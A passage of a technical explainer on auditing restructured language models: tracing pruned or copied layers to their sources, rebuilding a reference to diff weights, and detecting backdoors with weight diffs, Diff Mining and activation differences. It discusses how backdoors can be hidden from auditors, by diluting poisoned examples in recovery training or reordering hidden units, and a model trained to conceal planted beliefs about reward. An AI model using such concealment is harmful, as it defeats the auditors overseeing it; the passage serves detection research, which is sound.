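where n is the number of units and d is the difference between the two positions that a unit is paired with. Suppose the gate values pair units 1 to 4 with base units 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the up values give the same pairing, every d is zero and r is 1. If they give 3, 1, 2 and 4 instead, the last two units each differ by two positions, and r falls to 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

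For unrelated layers, the two pairings are independent shuffles, so r is close to zero. With 14,336 units, chance would produce a correlation above 0.03 only about once in 10,000 tries. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of one in 10,000 for the Llama 3.2 models. Comparing Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B takes 28 × 32 = 896 tests, so if the results behave like true p-values, the whole table should contain about 0.09 false matches on average.

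They applied the test to five pruned models. The fifth, Minitron-4B-Depth, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Nvidia cut down to 16 layers. Here are their maps, renumbered to start from 0, together with MDIR's map for SOLAR and its three additional matches for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Model | Base model | Sources of its layers, in order | Correct if subtracted by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | Mistral 7B | 0–23, 8–31 | 24 of 48 |
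| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0–9, 11–15, 17–21, 23–27, 29–31 | 10 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0–5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26, 29, 30, 31 | 6 of 16 |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 0–31 | 32 of 32 |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 0–7, 9, 11, one unmatched, 15–21, 24, 26–28, 30, 31 | 8 of 24 |
| Minitron-4B-Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | 0–14, 31 | 15 of 16 |

Meta evidently pruned both Llama 3.2 models in simple patterns. To make the 3B model, it removed every sixth layer from layer 10 onward. The mapping from Sheared LLaMA's layers to those of its original model is irregular, as expected when training decides which layers to keep.

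The test by Zhu and colleagues left layers 11 to 13 of Llama 3.2 1B unmatched, but MDIR traced them to base layers 23, 26 and 29. The two methods agree on the other 13 layers, which is good evidence for the map because one used attention weights and the other used feed-forward activations.

Sometimes a layer has no single source. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that took some parts from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues tested the matrices of its first block separately, using weights alone. The query and value matrices had p-values of about 10^−189 and 10^−114, but the gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which are no sign of a relation. With a table built only from value matrices, an auditor would have traced the whole block to Mistral. When an auditor suspects this kind of mixing, it is safer to make a separate table for each type of matrix.

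### Describing a layer without matching its units

Matching hidden units for every pair of layers is slow. An auditor can avoid it by describing each layer in a way that doesn't depend on the order of its units. Yun and Lim (2026), in *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy*, take each of a layer's two writers, subtract the average of every column, and compute

G = W · Wᵀ

This matrix has one row and one column for each channel. Every entry is a sum over all the hidden units (or head coordinates), so their order doesn't affect it. Leaving aside the averages, W = [1 2; 0 3] and its reordered version [2 1; 3 0] both give G = [5 6; 6 9]. Yun and Lim compare the G matrices of two layers using CKA and average the results for the two writers. They then combine that average with a second score, based on the norms of the layer's seven matrices.

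The method was developed to prune a model by finding layers that resemble each other and can be removed. The similarity it measures seems real. With 8 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers removed this way, the model averaged 53.8% on nine tests. The best method that chose layers by running the model reached 54.3%, and one that used only the size of the weights reached 43.1%.

Tracing layers from one model to another would be a new use of G. The auditor would have to match the channels first, and should probably leave out the norms, since unrelated layers can have similar norms. G also changes if someone scales a hidden unit's up row against its down column. And because the method relies on layers of the same model resembling each other, the true source may not stand out much from its neighbours. An auditor should test the method on a model whose layer map is already known before relying on it.

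### Turning the table into a map

The simplest rule is to match each layer of the derivative to the base layer with the best score. This is enough when the table of scores is as clear as MDIR's was for SOLAR. It also handles copied layers, because two derivative layers can match the same base layer. But the rule matches each layer separately, so noise in one layer's scores can produce a source that is implausible given the sources of its neighbours. It also assigns a source to every layer, including layers that have none, unless the auditor sets a minimum score.

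A one-to-one assignment uses the whole table at once and suits a model that has only lost layers. It fails when layers have been copied, because it can use each base layer only once. SOLAR has 48 layers and Mistral 7B has 32, so at least 16 of SOLAR's layers get no source. The result is worse if the two models have the same depth, because every layer then gets a source, even if it is the wrong one. For example, if a derivative's four layers come from base layers 0, 1, 1 and 3, the assignment has to match one of the two copies of layer 1 to base layer 2.

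Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, use this rule to compare models of different depths that take both images and text. They run each model and compute one number per layer for how strongly text tokens attend to image tokens, after filtering out rapid variations across the image. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to match each layer of the shallower model with a different layer of the deeper one, so that the total difference between the paired numbers is as small as possible. The deeper model's remaining layers are left unmatched.

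This method works very well as a provenance test. For pruned models, the final score ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 99.7% of the time. But it would be a poor way to map layers to their sources. Each layer has only one number, and pairing the layers in order of those numbers always gives the smallest possible total difference (other pairings may tie with it). The result can therefore ignore depth and match an early layer with a late one that has a similar value.

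Ordered matching rules that out by requiring the source layer numbers to increase. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues describe each layer by seven numbers, one per matrix, that measure how quickly each matrix's singular values fall off. They then find the ordered matching with the lowest average difference between these numbers. For Llama 3.2 3B, this matching skipped the same four layers of Llama 3.1 8B as the map by Zhu and colleagues. The method didn't require running either model or matching any channels.

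An ordered matching of layers always exists, even between unrelated models, so a plausible matching is not evidence that two models are related. Zhang and colleagues matched Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 3B, which is related to it, and with Qwen2.5-7B, which is not. The average difference was 3.7 times as large for Qwen2.5-7B, but the matched layers still had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama 3.2 3B.

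Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, add a cost for gaps. They compare layers by the singular values of two matrix products, one from the query and key matrices and one from the value and output matrices. Each layer that the matching skips between two matched layers adds a fixed penalty ρ, so the algorithm prefers layers that are close together. The best total for matching layer i of the shallower model with layer j of the deeper one is

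C(i, j) = D(i, j) + min over k < j of [C(i − 1, k) + (j − k − 1) · ρ]

where D is the difference between the two layers and k is the partner of the previous layer.

Models with copied layers violate the ordering. In SOLAR, base layer 8 follows base layer 23, and in Goliath the layer numbering drops at eight points. An ordered one-to-one matching can find sources for at most 32 of SOLAR's 48 layers and 80 of Goliath's 137. Zhang and Goldstein also recommend an ordered matching for reading MDIR's tables, but on their table for SOLAR it would leave a third of the layers without a source.

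Wang and colleagues average the differences over the matched layers only, so unmatched copies don't affect the final score. Their method gave an 11-billion-parameter expansion of Mistral 7B a similarity of 0.976, nearly the highest score it gave to any model. The score correctly identifies the base model but doesn't show whether every layer was matched.

### A rule that allows jumps

Developers usually copy or keep layers in consecutive runs, and each new run can start anywhere. A matching rule should therefore favour consecutive source layers but allow a jump in either direction. The rule below is derived from that requirement and is not a published method.

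Let S(j, i) be the similarity between layer j of the derivative and layer i of the base model, and let s(j) be the source that the map gives to layer j. A jump is any step where s(j) is not s(j − 1) + 1. The best map is the one with the highest value of

Σ S(j, s(j)) − λ · (number of jumps)

where λ is the cost of a jump. The auditor can find it by working through the table one row at a time. Let F(j, i) be the best total for layers 0 to j if layer j comes from base layer i, and let B(j − 1) be the highest total in the previous row. Then F(0, i) = S(0, i), and for later rows

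F(j, i) = S(j, i) + max[F(j − 1, i − 1), B(j − 1) − λ]

The first option continues the current run, and the second jumps from the best position so far. For i = 0, only the jump is possible. The auditor records which option gave the higher total in each cell, then follows the choices back from the highest total in the last row. This is a form of the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most likely path through a sequence. It takes a fraction of a second for a table of this size.

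Here is a small invented example. The base model has four layers, and the derivative repeats layers 1 and 2, so the true map is 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. Noise has spoiled the third row:

| Derivative's layer | Base 0 | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
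| 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Taking the best match in each row gives 0, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3, which is wrong for layer 2. A one-to-one assignment, ordered or not, leaves layers 2 and 3 without a source. With λ = 0.3, the new rule finds the correct source for all six layers. At layer 2, continuing the run to base layer 2 gives a total of 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, while jumping to base layer 3 gives 1.7 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.8. At layer 3, the jump back to base layer 1 is worth the 0.3 penalty. The complete map scores 4.4 − 0.3 = 4.1, compared with 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9 for the row-by-row choice.

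The penalty λ has to be large enough that noise can't produce a jump, which here means more than 0.1. It also has to be smaller than the typical score of a true match, or the rule would miss layers that stand alone, like most of those in the upper half of Llama 3.2 1B, whose correct map has eight jumps. SOLAR's map has one jump, and LLaMA Pro's and Goliath's have eight each. λ is the same for a jump of any length, unlike the penalty that Wang and colleagues use. A fixed penalty seems right for a model like Minitron-4B-Depth, where Nvidia removed 16 consecutive layers in what was probably a single decision.

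To allow for layers generated from scratch, the auditor can add a "no source" column with a fixed, low score. For a frankenmerge, the table can have columns for every parent, and moving from one parent to another counts as a jump. If the scores are p-values like MDIR's, the auditor should take their logarithms and cap them so that one extreme value doesn't outweigh the rest of the table.

The preference for runs can also assign a source when the weights provide no evidence for one. In Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, the unmatched layer sits between layers from base layers 11 and 15. If the order is intact, its source must be 12, 13 or 14. The rule would choose 12 or 14, because either one extends a neighbouring run and so requires one fewer jump, even though nothing about the model makes 13 less likely. An auditor should therefore mark any source that rests on its neighbours alone, and test it on matrices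 that were not used to build the table. Zhang and Goldstein do something similar when they match layers by their value matrices and then test Q, K and up separately for each matched pair.

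## What does the diff show once the parts are matched?

Once an auditor knows where every layer came from, the rest is mostly bookkeeping. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the base model, and any closer ancestor that the developer has published.
2. Match the channels through the embedding tables.
3. Find the source of each layer.
4. Within each pair of layers, match the heads and the hidden units.
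5. Put the base model through the same copying, selection, splitting and scaling. The result is the rebuilt reference.
6. Subtract the rebuilt reference from the derivative, matrix by matrix.

The auditor restructures the base model, and doesn't try to undo the restructuring of the derivative, because nobody can restore what pruning removed. For a matrix in layer j of the derivative, with source layer s(j), steps 5 and 6 amount to

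ΔW = W′_j − c · S_out W_s(j) S_inᵀ

The selection matrices S_out and S_in now also put the surviving rows and columns in the derivative's order. The factor c is 1 unless someone rescaled the matrix.

Before decoding a writer's diff, the auditor multiplies its directions by S_outᵀ to map them from the derivative's channels back to the base model's, with zeros for the removed ones. The lenses that Petrowitsch and colleagues use for decoding assume the base model's later layers, but different layers may follow in a deepened model. It would make more sense to fit the lens on the rebuilt reference, which contains only trusted weights, so the auditor still never has to run the suspect model. But a rebuilt reference can work very badly before recovery training, and a lens fitted to it then may be of little use.

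### Parts with no exact reference

Routers, re-initialised hidden units and newly generated layers may have no source in the base model. If the recipe fixes their starting values, as with LLaMA Pro's output matrices, which start at zero, the auditor subtracts those values. Otherwise, the auditor can only examine the whole matrix.

Parts without a source belong in a separate list. A trained matrix usually has much stronger directions than a fine-tuning diff, so these parts would take all the top places in a shared ranking. The list should also include the share of the model it covers. For Qwen2-57B-A14B, it includes about half of every expert.

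Sometimes the source is known but the exact starting weights aren't. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enlarge models that are already mixtures of experts. They double the number of experts by copying each expert and its router row, then adding random noise to the copy, with 1% of the spread of the original weights, to help the copies specialise. The router can therefore be compared with the original too, unlike in a mixture made from a dense model. But without the random seed, the noise can't be subtracted, so it remains in the diff of every new expert, at about 1% of the size of the weights. The clean fine-tunes that Khilar measured changed the weights by about a tenth of that. A sharply concentrated change could still stand out, because the noise is spread over all directions. In an expert from the smaller model that Wang and colleagues enlarged, the strongest direction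 of the noise would have about 0.07% of the weights' norm.

### A six-layer example

Suppose that a base model has layers 0 to 3, and a developer repeats the middle two to get layers 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. Someone then fine-tunes the model in a way that changes only the second copy of layer 2, which is layer 4 of the derivative. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each layer a single matrix with a norm of 100, make the four base matrices unrelated, and let the change be a single direction of strength 1:

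W′₄ = W₂ + 1 · uvᵀ

where u and v have length 1. The two ways of subtracting give these norms:

| Derivative's layer | Source | Same-number diff | Repaired diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 141 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Undefined | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | Undefined | 0 |

Comparing layers with the same number produces a huge false alarm in layer 3 and misses the real change in layer 4. Decoding the layer 3 diff would give directions that base layers 1 and 3 already had. Counting layers from the top of the model finds the change in layer 4, but it also pairs layer 2 with base layer 0, which produces another false alarm, a diff of 141. An auditor who tried both methods would see two huge diffs from mismatched layers and a tiny one from the real change.

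The repaired diff is zero everywhere except in layer 4, where the singular value decomposition returns exactly one piece, with output direction u, input pattern v and strength 1. This is the best possible result, and it depends on nobody having trained the rest of the model.

### Reading two copies of one layer

Layers 2 and 4 of the example both come from base layer 2, so each has its own diff:

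D₂ = W′₂ − W₂ and D₄ = W′₄ − W₂

As with experts, averaging the two copies' diffs, ½(D₂ + D₄), keeps what both copies learned. Subtracting one from the other, D₄ − D₂, leaves what only one copy learned, and here it keeps the planted change at full strength.

A direction in the difference could come from either copy, and its sign is arbitrary. To find out which copy changed, the auditor takes the pair u and v from the difference and computes

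uᵀD₂v and uᵀD₄v

which measure how strongly each copy's own diff contains that piece. In the example the results are 0 and 1, so the change is in layer 4.

Now suppose that recovery training moved both copies by 10, and that ρ is the cosine similarity between those two movements. The recovery training then contributes

10 · √(2 − 2ρ)

to the difference. That is 4.5 if ρ is 0.9, 10 if ρ is 0.5, and 14.1 if the movements are unrelated. Subtracting the copies therefore reduces the clutter only when ρ is above 0.5. The auditor can estimate ρ from the cosine similarity of D₂ and D₄, as long as recovery training accounts for most of both diffs.

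Two copies of a layer can also diverge without tampering, because they sit at different depths. Wang and colleagues stacked two copies of a 20-layer mixture-of-experts model and trained the result for 16,000 steps. Layers 0 and 20 both started as base layer 0, but by the end the average norm of their expert weights had grown by 9% and 14% respectively. Norms usually rise with depth in trained models, and layer 20 grew more because it was now among later layers with larger weights. Some of the difference between these two layers comes from the model adjusting to the point where the copies were joined, and an auditor shouldn't mistake it for tampering.

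In their experiments, duplicating each layer in place (layer map 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on) worked better than stacking once the base model was well trained. Copies made this way start out next to each other and might stay more alike, which would make the difference between them easier to interpret.

*Growing to See* (2026) compares groups of four layers within image models that were grown by copying layers. The copying pattern is still visible in the similarities between groups, but in one of the two types of model the strongest similarities weakened with longer training.

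### How much recovery training moves the weights

Restructured models usually need a lot of further training. The Sheared LLaMA models received about 50 billion tokens after pruning, and Qwen2-57B-A14B received 4.5 trillion after upcycling. The upcycled 15-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues was trained on one trillion tokens, and Wang and colleagues used a one-trillion-token dataset to grow a model from 17 to 70 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining SOLAR but don't say how many tokens they used.

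Measurements of how far the weights moved are rarer. Where only a cosine similarity is available, the last column assumes that the norms stayed equal:

| Model | Further training | Measurement | Diff, as a share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcycled 2B model, low learning rate (He and colleagues) | 110 billion tokens | Cosine close to 1 | Small |
| Same model, learning rate raised again (He and colleagues) | 110 billion tokens | Cosine 0.6–0.7 | 77–89% |
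| Mixture of experts stacked to 40 layers (Wang and colleagues) | About 67 billion tokens | Norms up by 5–14% | At least 5–14% |
| 24-layer model doubled to 48 (*CHERRY*) | 50 billion tokens | Cosine below 0.35 | Above 114% |

The third row gives only a minimum, because a matrix can change a great deal without changing its norm.

The number of tokens clearly isn't the main factor, since the first two rows differ only in the learning rate, which was 0.00002 in the first and peaked at up to 0.0002 in the second. The higher rates also gave the better model, so developers have a good reason to use them even though they make the diff harder to read. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* reports a peak rate of 0.0003 for a deepened model, with the decay to zero only in the last tenth of training. Rates aren't strictly comparable between models, but this model's weights probably moved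 a long way too.

Returning to the six-layer example, suppose that recovery training moved every layer by the same amount, in directions unrelated to the planted change. Let the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. The table shows the strongest direction that recovery training would produce in two cases, one where its diff looks like random noise and one where it is as concentrated as the instruction-tuning diff that Altaf measured, with 4.2% of its energy in the top direction:

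| Size of recovery diff | Norm of layer 4's whole diff | Strongest recovery direction, noise-like | Strongest recovery direction, concentrated | Planted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 80.01 | 2.5 | 16 | 1 |

At 10, layer 4's norm no longer stands out from those of the other layers. The planted direction would still rank first if the rest of the diff were noise, but real training concentrates its changes in fewer directions, and a few of those would probably rank higher. At 80, ranking by strength would not find the planted direction. A diff of that size has 4,096 directions with a typical strength of 80/64, or 1.25, so the planted one is weaker than a direction from the middle of the list and falls well outside the top 20 that Zhong and Raghunathan keep.

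The top directions would probably describe the purpose of the legitimate training instead. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to commercial instruction-following models, they found directions related to mathematical problem solving, emoji, and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could confirm such findings for OLMo, whose developers publish its fine-tuning data. These directions are useful for learning what a developer cared about, but a backdoor's directions might rank below them.

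A backdoor is harder to detect if someone hides the poisoned examples in the recovery data. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each would make up 0.001% of a 50-billion-token run. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that when the poisoned share is small, the top directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data, but they didn't test how quickly detection gets worse as the share falls. A backdoor that the model can learn from a few examples might still leave a fairly strong direction, since each example changes the weights most while the model still gets it wrong.

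The recovery diff drops out only if the developer published a checkpoint from after the recovery training, which the auditor can then subtract.

### Why a match doesn't make the diff readable

A strong provenance result doesn't show that the diff will be informative, even though the p-values can have thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Matching the parts and interpreting the differences between them depend on different properties of the weights.

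A hidden unit is still easy to match to its source when their similarity has fallen to 0.3. But if the two rows have equal norm, the diff at that similarity is √(2 − 0.6), or 118% of the size of the weights. Subtracting a random unit would give 141%, so a correct match can still leave a diff almost as large as a completely wrong one.

Zhang and Goldstein's channel match also worked even when the added noise was as large as the embeddings. If fine-tuning had changed those embeddings by 1% before the noise was added, the noise would be a hundred times as large as the change, and the subtraction would not separate them. An auditor can judge whether a diff is readable by its size in each matrix, but not by how small the p-value is.

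An auditor can still learn from a large diff if they know what ordinary training does to a model and can look for departures from it.

### Calibrating against clean fine-tunes

Khilar's method for ordinary fine-tunes scores each vocabulary token by how strongly the changed readers respond to it. A backdoor's trigger should score unusually high.

The raw scores are nearly useless. Two fine-tunes of the same base model, neither containing a backdoor, gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The scores mostly measure a property of the base model, since almost any fine-tune of it strengthens the same directions.

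Khilar therefore trains at least five clean fine-tunes and a sixth to serve as the reference. The diff is the suspect's weights minus the reference's. Every pair among the five also gives a diff, which makes ten, and these show how much each token's score varies when nothing is wrong. With μ for a token's average over the ten and s for its standard deviation, the calibrated score is

z = (score − μ) / s

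Say that one token scores 9 in the suspect, and that its clean scores average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is only 0.5. Another scores 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10. The first token has the higher raw score and the second is the one worth investigating. (These numbers are invented.)

Khilar tested both raw and calibrated scores on three backdoors, and found the trigger in all three with the calibrated scores but in none with the raw scores. The clean models don't have to be trained on the suspect's task, which the auditor rarely knows.

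A difference in training recipe is more of a problem. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the detector flagged two of six as backdoored. Scaling each block's diff to the size of a typical clean one removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in the test. But a change of learning rate is a very mild mismatch compared with restructuring and 50 billion tokens of recovery training.

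### Clean models to compare a restructured one with

When a model is a fine-tune of a public restructured model such as SOLAR, the auditor can compare it with other fine-tunes of the same model. These have the same layers in the same order, so the comparison needs no repair. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5 7B in July 2025, but a less popular model may have only a handful. Public fine-tunes also aren't guaranteed to be clean. The auditor could realistically train five small fine-tunes instead.

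It is much harder if the suspect is the restructured model itself, because the clean population would have to consist of models that went through the same restructuring and similar recovery training. Llama 3.1 8B has at least three pruned descendants, the two small Llama 3.2 models and Minitron-4B-Depth, but they differ in shape and training. Five new recovery runs like Sheared LLaMA's would take 250 billion tokens in total.

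Wang and colleagues give the best evidence on whether models with a different restructuring could stand in. They took one mixture-of-experts model, doubled its layers to make one model and its experts to make another, and trained both on the same data. To compare them, they renumbered the deepened model's layers to match the base, left out the added layers and experts, and subtracted the base weights from both. This is a repaired diff, although they used it to study training rather than to look for harm.

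The cosine similarity between the two diffs was 0.63 after 2,000 steps and 0.42 after 20,000. It fell most in the experts, from 0.61 to 0.39, and least in the embeddings, from 0.78 to 0.71. So the two models learned something in common, but not enough for subtraction to cancel most of the diff. With diffs of equal size and a similarity of 0.42, subtracting one from the other leaves 108% of the original size, which is worse than not subtracting. Even with the best scaling factor, 91% remains. Two models with the same restructuring would probably have more similar diffs, and the embeddings look like the most promising place to calibrate between models with different restructurings.

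Khilar's method uses only layers 0 to 8, which helps with restructured models because developers often leave the early layers in place. In SOLAR, Llama 3.2 3B and Minitron-4B-Depth, each of these nine layers has the same number as the source layer it came from. In LLaMA Pro, only the first four do. The method also gives one score per token, so in principle an auditor could compare models of different widths without matching their channels.

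Experts copied from the same block in a mixture of experts have gone through the same training run, so an auditor could assess each expert's response to a token using the others' responses as a baseline. This would require no outside models, but it would miss any change that all the experts share.

Khilar tested calibration only on models of up to half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites a different weights-only detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, however, that detector ranked a backdoored model above a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

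### Direct tests of a repaired diff

Searches of arXiv found no experiment in which anyone planted a harmful behaviour in a restructured model, rebuilt the reference and looked for the behaviour in the diff. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the case for repaired diffs rests on arithmetic and on results from ordinary fine-tunes.

The closest evidence is the shuffling test by Petrowitsch and colleagues, which pushed the best whale word from 1st to 101st place. They didn't try to match the units again, but we can predict the result here. The test shuffled the units, which changes only their order, and rescaled them by a power of two, which normally causes no rounding in a computer's number format. Undoing both changes would restore the original weights exactly and return the word to 1st place. Finding the right order should also be easy, because a light fine-tune leaves each unit almost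 identical to its source.

This prediction doesn't extend to a model that has had recovery training, because the planted directions may be too weak to see even if the matching succeeds. Matching also wouldn't help if the auditor looked in the wrong matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another whale model by changing only the readers. It mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but the diff of every writer was exactly zero. The best whale word ranked 261st, and rearranging the writers could not have improved that rank.

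A proper test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could deepen a small open model by SOLAR's recipe, save checkpoints throughout the recovery training, and fine-tune the same backdoor into each one. Subtracting the rebuilt reference from each backdoored model would show how the rank of the telltale word changes during recovery training. Each checkpoint would also need a clean control trained on the same prompts, because a word that ranks high in both models is not evidence of the backdoor. A second series, with the poisoned examples mixed into the recovery data, would cover the case where there is no clean checkpoint to subtract.

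## What can be compared when the weights cannot be matched?

An auditor can also run two models on the same text and compare their internal activations or the probabilities they give to the next token. Neither comparison requires matching heads or hidden units. Unlike decoding a weight diff, this method requires the auditor to run the suspect model, but ordinary web text is enough. The input doesn't have to contain the trigger, as it does for the monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan. Running the model also reveals changes that a weight diff misses, such as the effects of repeated layers or a new router.

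### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ranks the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely on ordinary text. It runs both models on about 1,000 web texts and uses the first 30 positions of each. At every position, it subtracts the base model's token scores (logits) from the derivative's and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would appear in about 30 lists by chance.

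The method can detect changes that never show in the model's answers. Suppose that at some position the score for "whale" rises from −2 to 1, while the score for the most likely word stays at 12. The model is still about 60,000 times as likely to produce that word as "whale", but a rise of 3 may be enough to put "whale" on the list.

In one test, Kocher and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about which answers AI training rewards, which it had also been trained to hide. The top-ranked tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to the belief that recipes containing chocolate score higher. The choice of text matters, because Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish.

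An auditor can compare two models directly only if they share a vocabulary, but their layers, widths and experts can differ. Pruning, copying layers and upcycling usually don't change the vocabulary, so an auditor could compare Sheared LLaMA 1.3B directly with Llama 2 7B. If the vocabularies differ, the auditor can still compare the models' written answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that a language model describing differences between answers did about as well as a method that compares internal features. But written answers are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts triggers it.

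Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on fine-tunes, and restructured models could be harder to audit. The list of tokens with the largest score increases would also include tokens that recovery training made more likely, such as Korean words in a model retrained on Korean text. A change in the model's overall confidence could mislead the auditor too. If every score in the derivative were 1.1 times the base model's, each increase would be 0.1 times the original score, and the largest increases would belong to the tokens the base model already scored highest.

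The unmodified base model is probably a better reference here than the restructured model before recovery training. Restructuring can ruin a model's predictions until recovery training repairs them, so a comparison with the restructured model would mostly show that repair.

Kocher and colleagues also sorted the raised tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, one group contained baking words and another was mostly about code. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. The same technique might separate the effects of recovery training from those of a later fine-tune, but they didn't test this.

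### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares the residual streams of a base model and its derivative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run both models on 10,000 web texts and record the stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each of the five positions, they subtract the base model's stream from the derivative's and average the differences over all the texts.

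The logit lens or Patchscope can decode the average difference into words. Patchscope puts this vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and the model then outputs the word that the vector resembles. Adding the average difference to the derivative's residual stream during generation tends to produce text like the fine-tuning data.

In tests on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, an AI agent that could see the ADL results and send the model five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the ADL results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

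These models were unusually easy to read because all their training examples had something in common. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the signal considerably. With equal amounts of each, on average the agents no longer identified more than the general topic. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio Kocher and colleagues tested, up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning text. Poisoned examples hidden in recovery data could be far more diluted than in these tests.

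The prospects are better if the harmful fine-tuning came after the recovery training. Minder and colleagues compared narrow fine-tunes of chat models with the original base models. The agent did about as well as before, even though the difference also contained everything the models had learned from chat training.

ADL subtracts one model's residual stream from the other's, so the two models need the same channels in the same order and layers at comparable stages of processing. Upcycled models usually meet both conditions. If a model has lost channels, the auditor first has to select the surviving channels in the base model. For a sliced model, the auditor also has to apply the rotation used in slicing.

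Copied layers cause a less obvious problem when choosing which layers to compare. The middle layers don't correspond, because Mistral 7B's is layer 16 and SOLAR's is layer 24, which is a copy of Mistral's layer 8. Comparing SOLAR's layer 24 with Mistral's layer 8 matches the weights but not the inputs, since 24 layers have already processed the stream entering the SOLAR layer and only 8 have processed the stream entering the Mistral layer. The rebuilt reference avoids both problems because it has the same layers as SOLAR in the same order.

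Deleted layers also leave their mark on the difference. As Yun and colleagues explain, the stream that reaches the first layer after the gap lacks exactly what the deleted layers would have added. If an auditor subtracts the original model's stream at that point, the result before any further training is

(h) − (h + Δ) = −Δ

where h is the stream before the gap and Δ is the deleted layers' contribution. Decoding this would describe the deleted layers, not fine-tuning. With the rebuilt reference the difference starts at zero, but it then includes all of the recovery training.

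### A comparison on one backdoored model

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these methods with the weight diff on the model with a whale backdoor, before and after they reordered its hidden units. The table shows the rank of the best whale word:

| Method | Original order | Hidden units reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Weight diff, J++-lens | 1 | 101 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 131 |
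| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 2 |

The last three rows had to stay the same because the reordering changes neither the residual stream nor the output. Reordering the channels would have disrupted ADL too, but not Diff Mining. The table also shows how much ADL depends on the decoder. With the logit lens, an auditor would have to read 130 other words before reaching one about whales.

Other backdoors leave little trace on ordinary text. Diff Mining and ADL fail on these, but the weight diff still works, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

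### Layer maps learned from activations

When two models differ in depth and width, an auditor can train a small network to translate one model's activations into the other's. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced such a network, MATCHA, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (October 2026). For each prompt, it takes the residual stream at the last token after every layer of the source model and predicts the same for every layer of the target model.

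The translation has two steps. MATCHA first gives each target layer a weighted mixture of the source layers:

mixture for target layer i = Σ αᵢⱼ · (stream after source layer j)

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each target layer and can change from prompt to prompt. The auditor can read the table of these weights as a layer map. A second step, the same for all layers, converts the mixture to the target model's channels.

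Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on about 1,000 conversations for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They then measured how often the translated activation was closer to the true activation for the same prompt than to any other activation. With MATCHA, this happened 81% of the time when translating from smaller to larger models and 85% of the time from larger to smaller. With the best alternative, which pairs layers at the same relative depth, the figures were 69% and 76%.

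The learned maps mostly follow depth, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers. Limiting each target layer to one source layer made the translation worse. The maps are therefore unsuitable for a weight diff, which requires knowing which single layer each layer's weights came from. A good translation isn't evidence of shared weights, since in 30 of the 42 pairs the models come from different families. The same caution applies to activation-based provenance tests.

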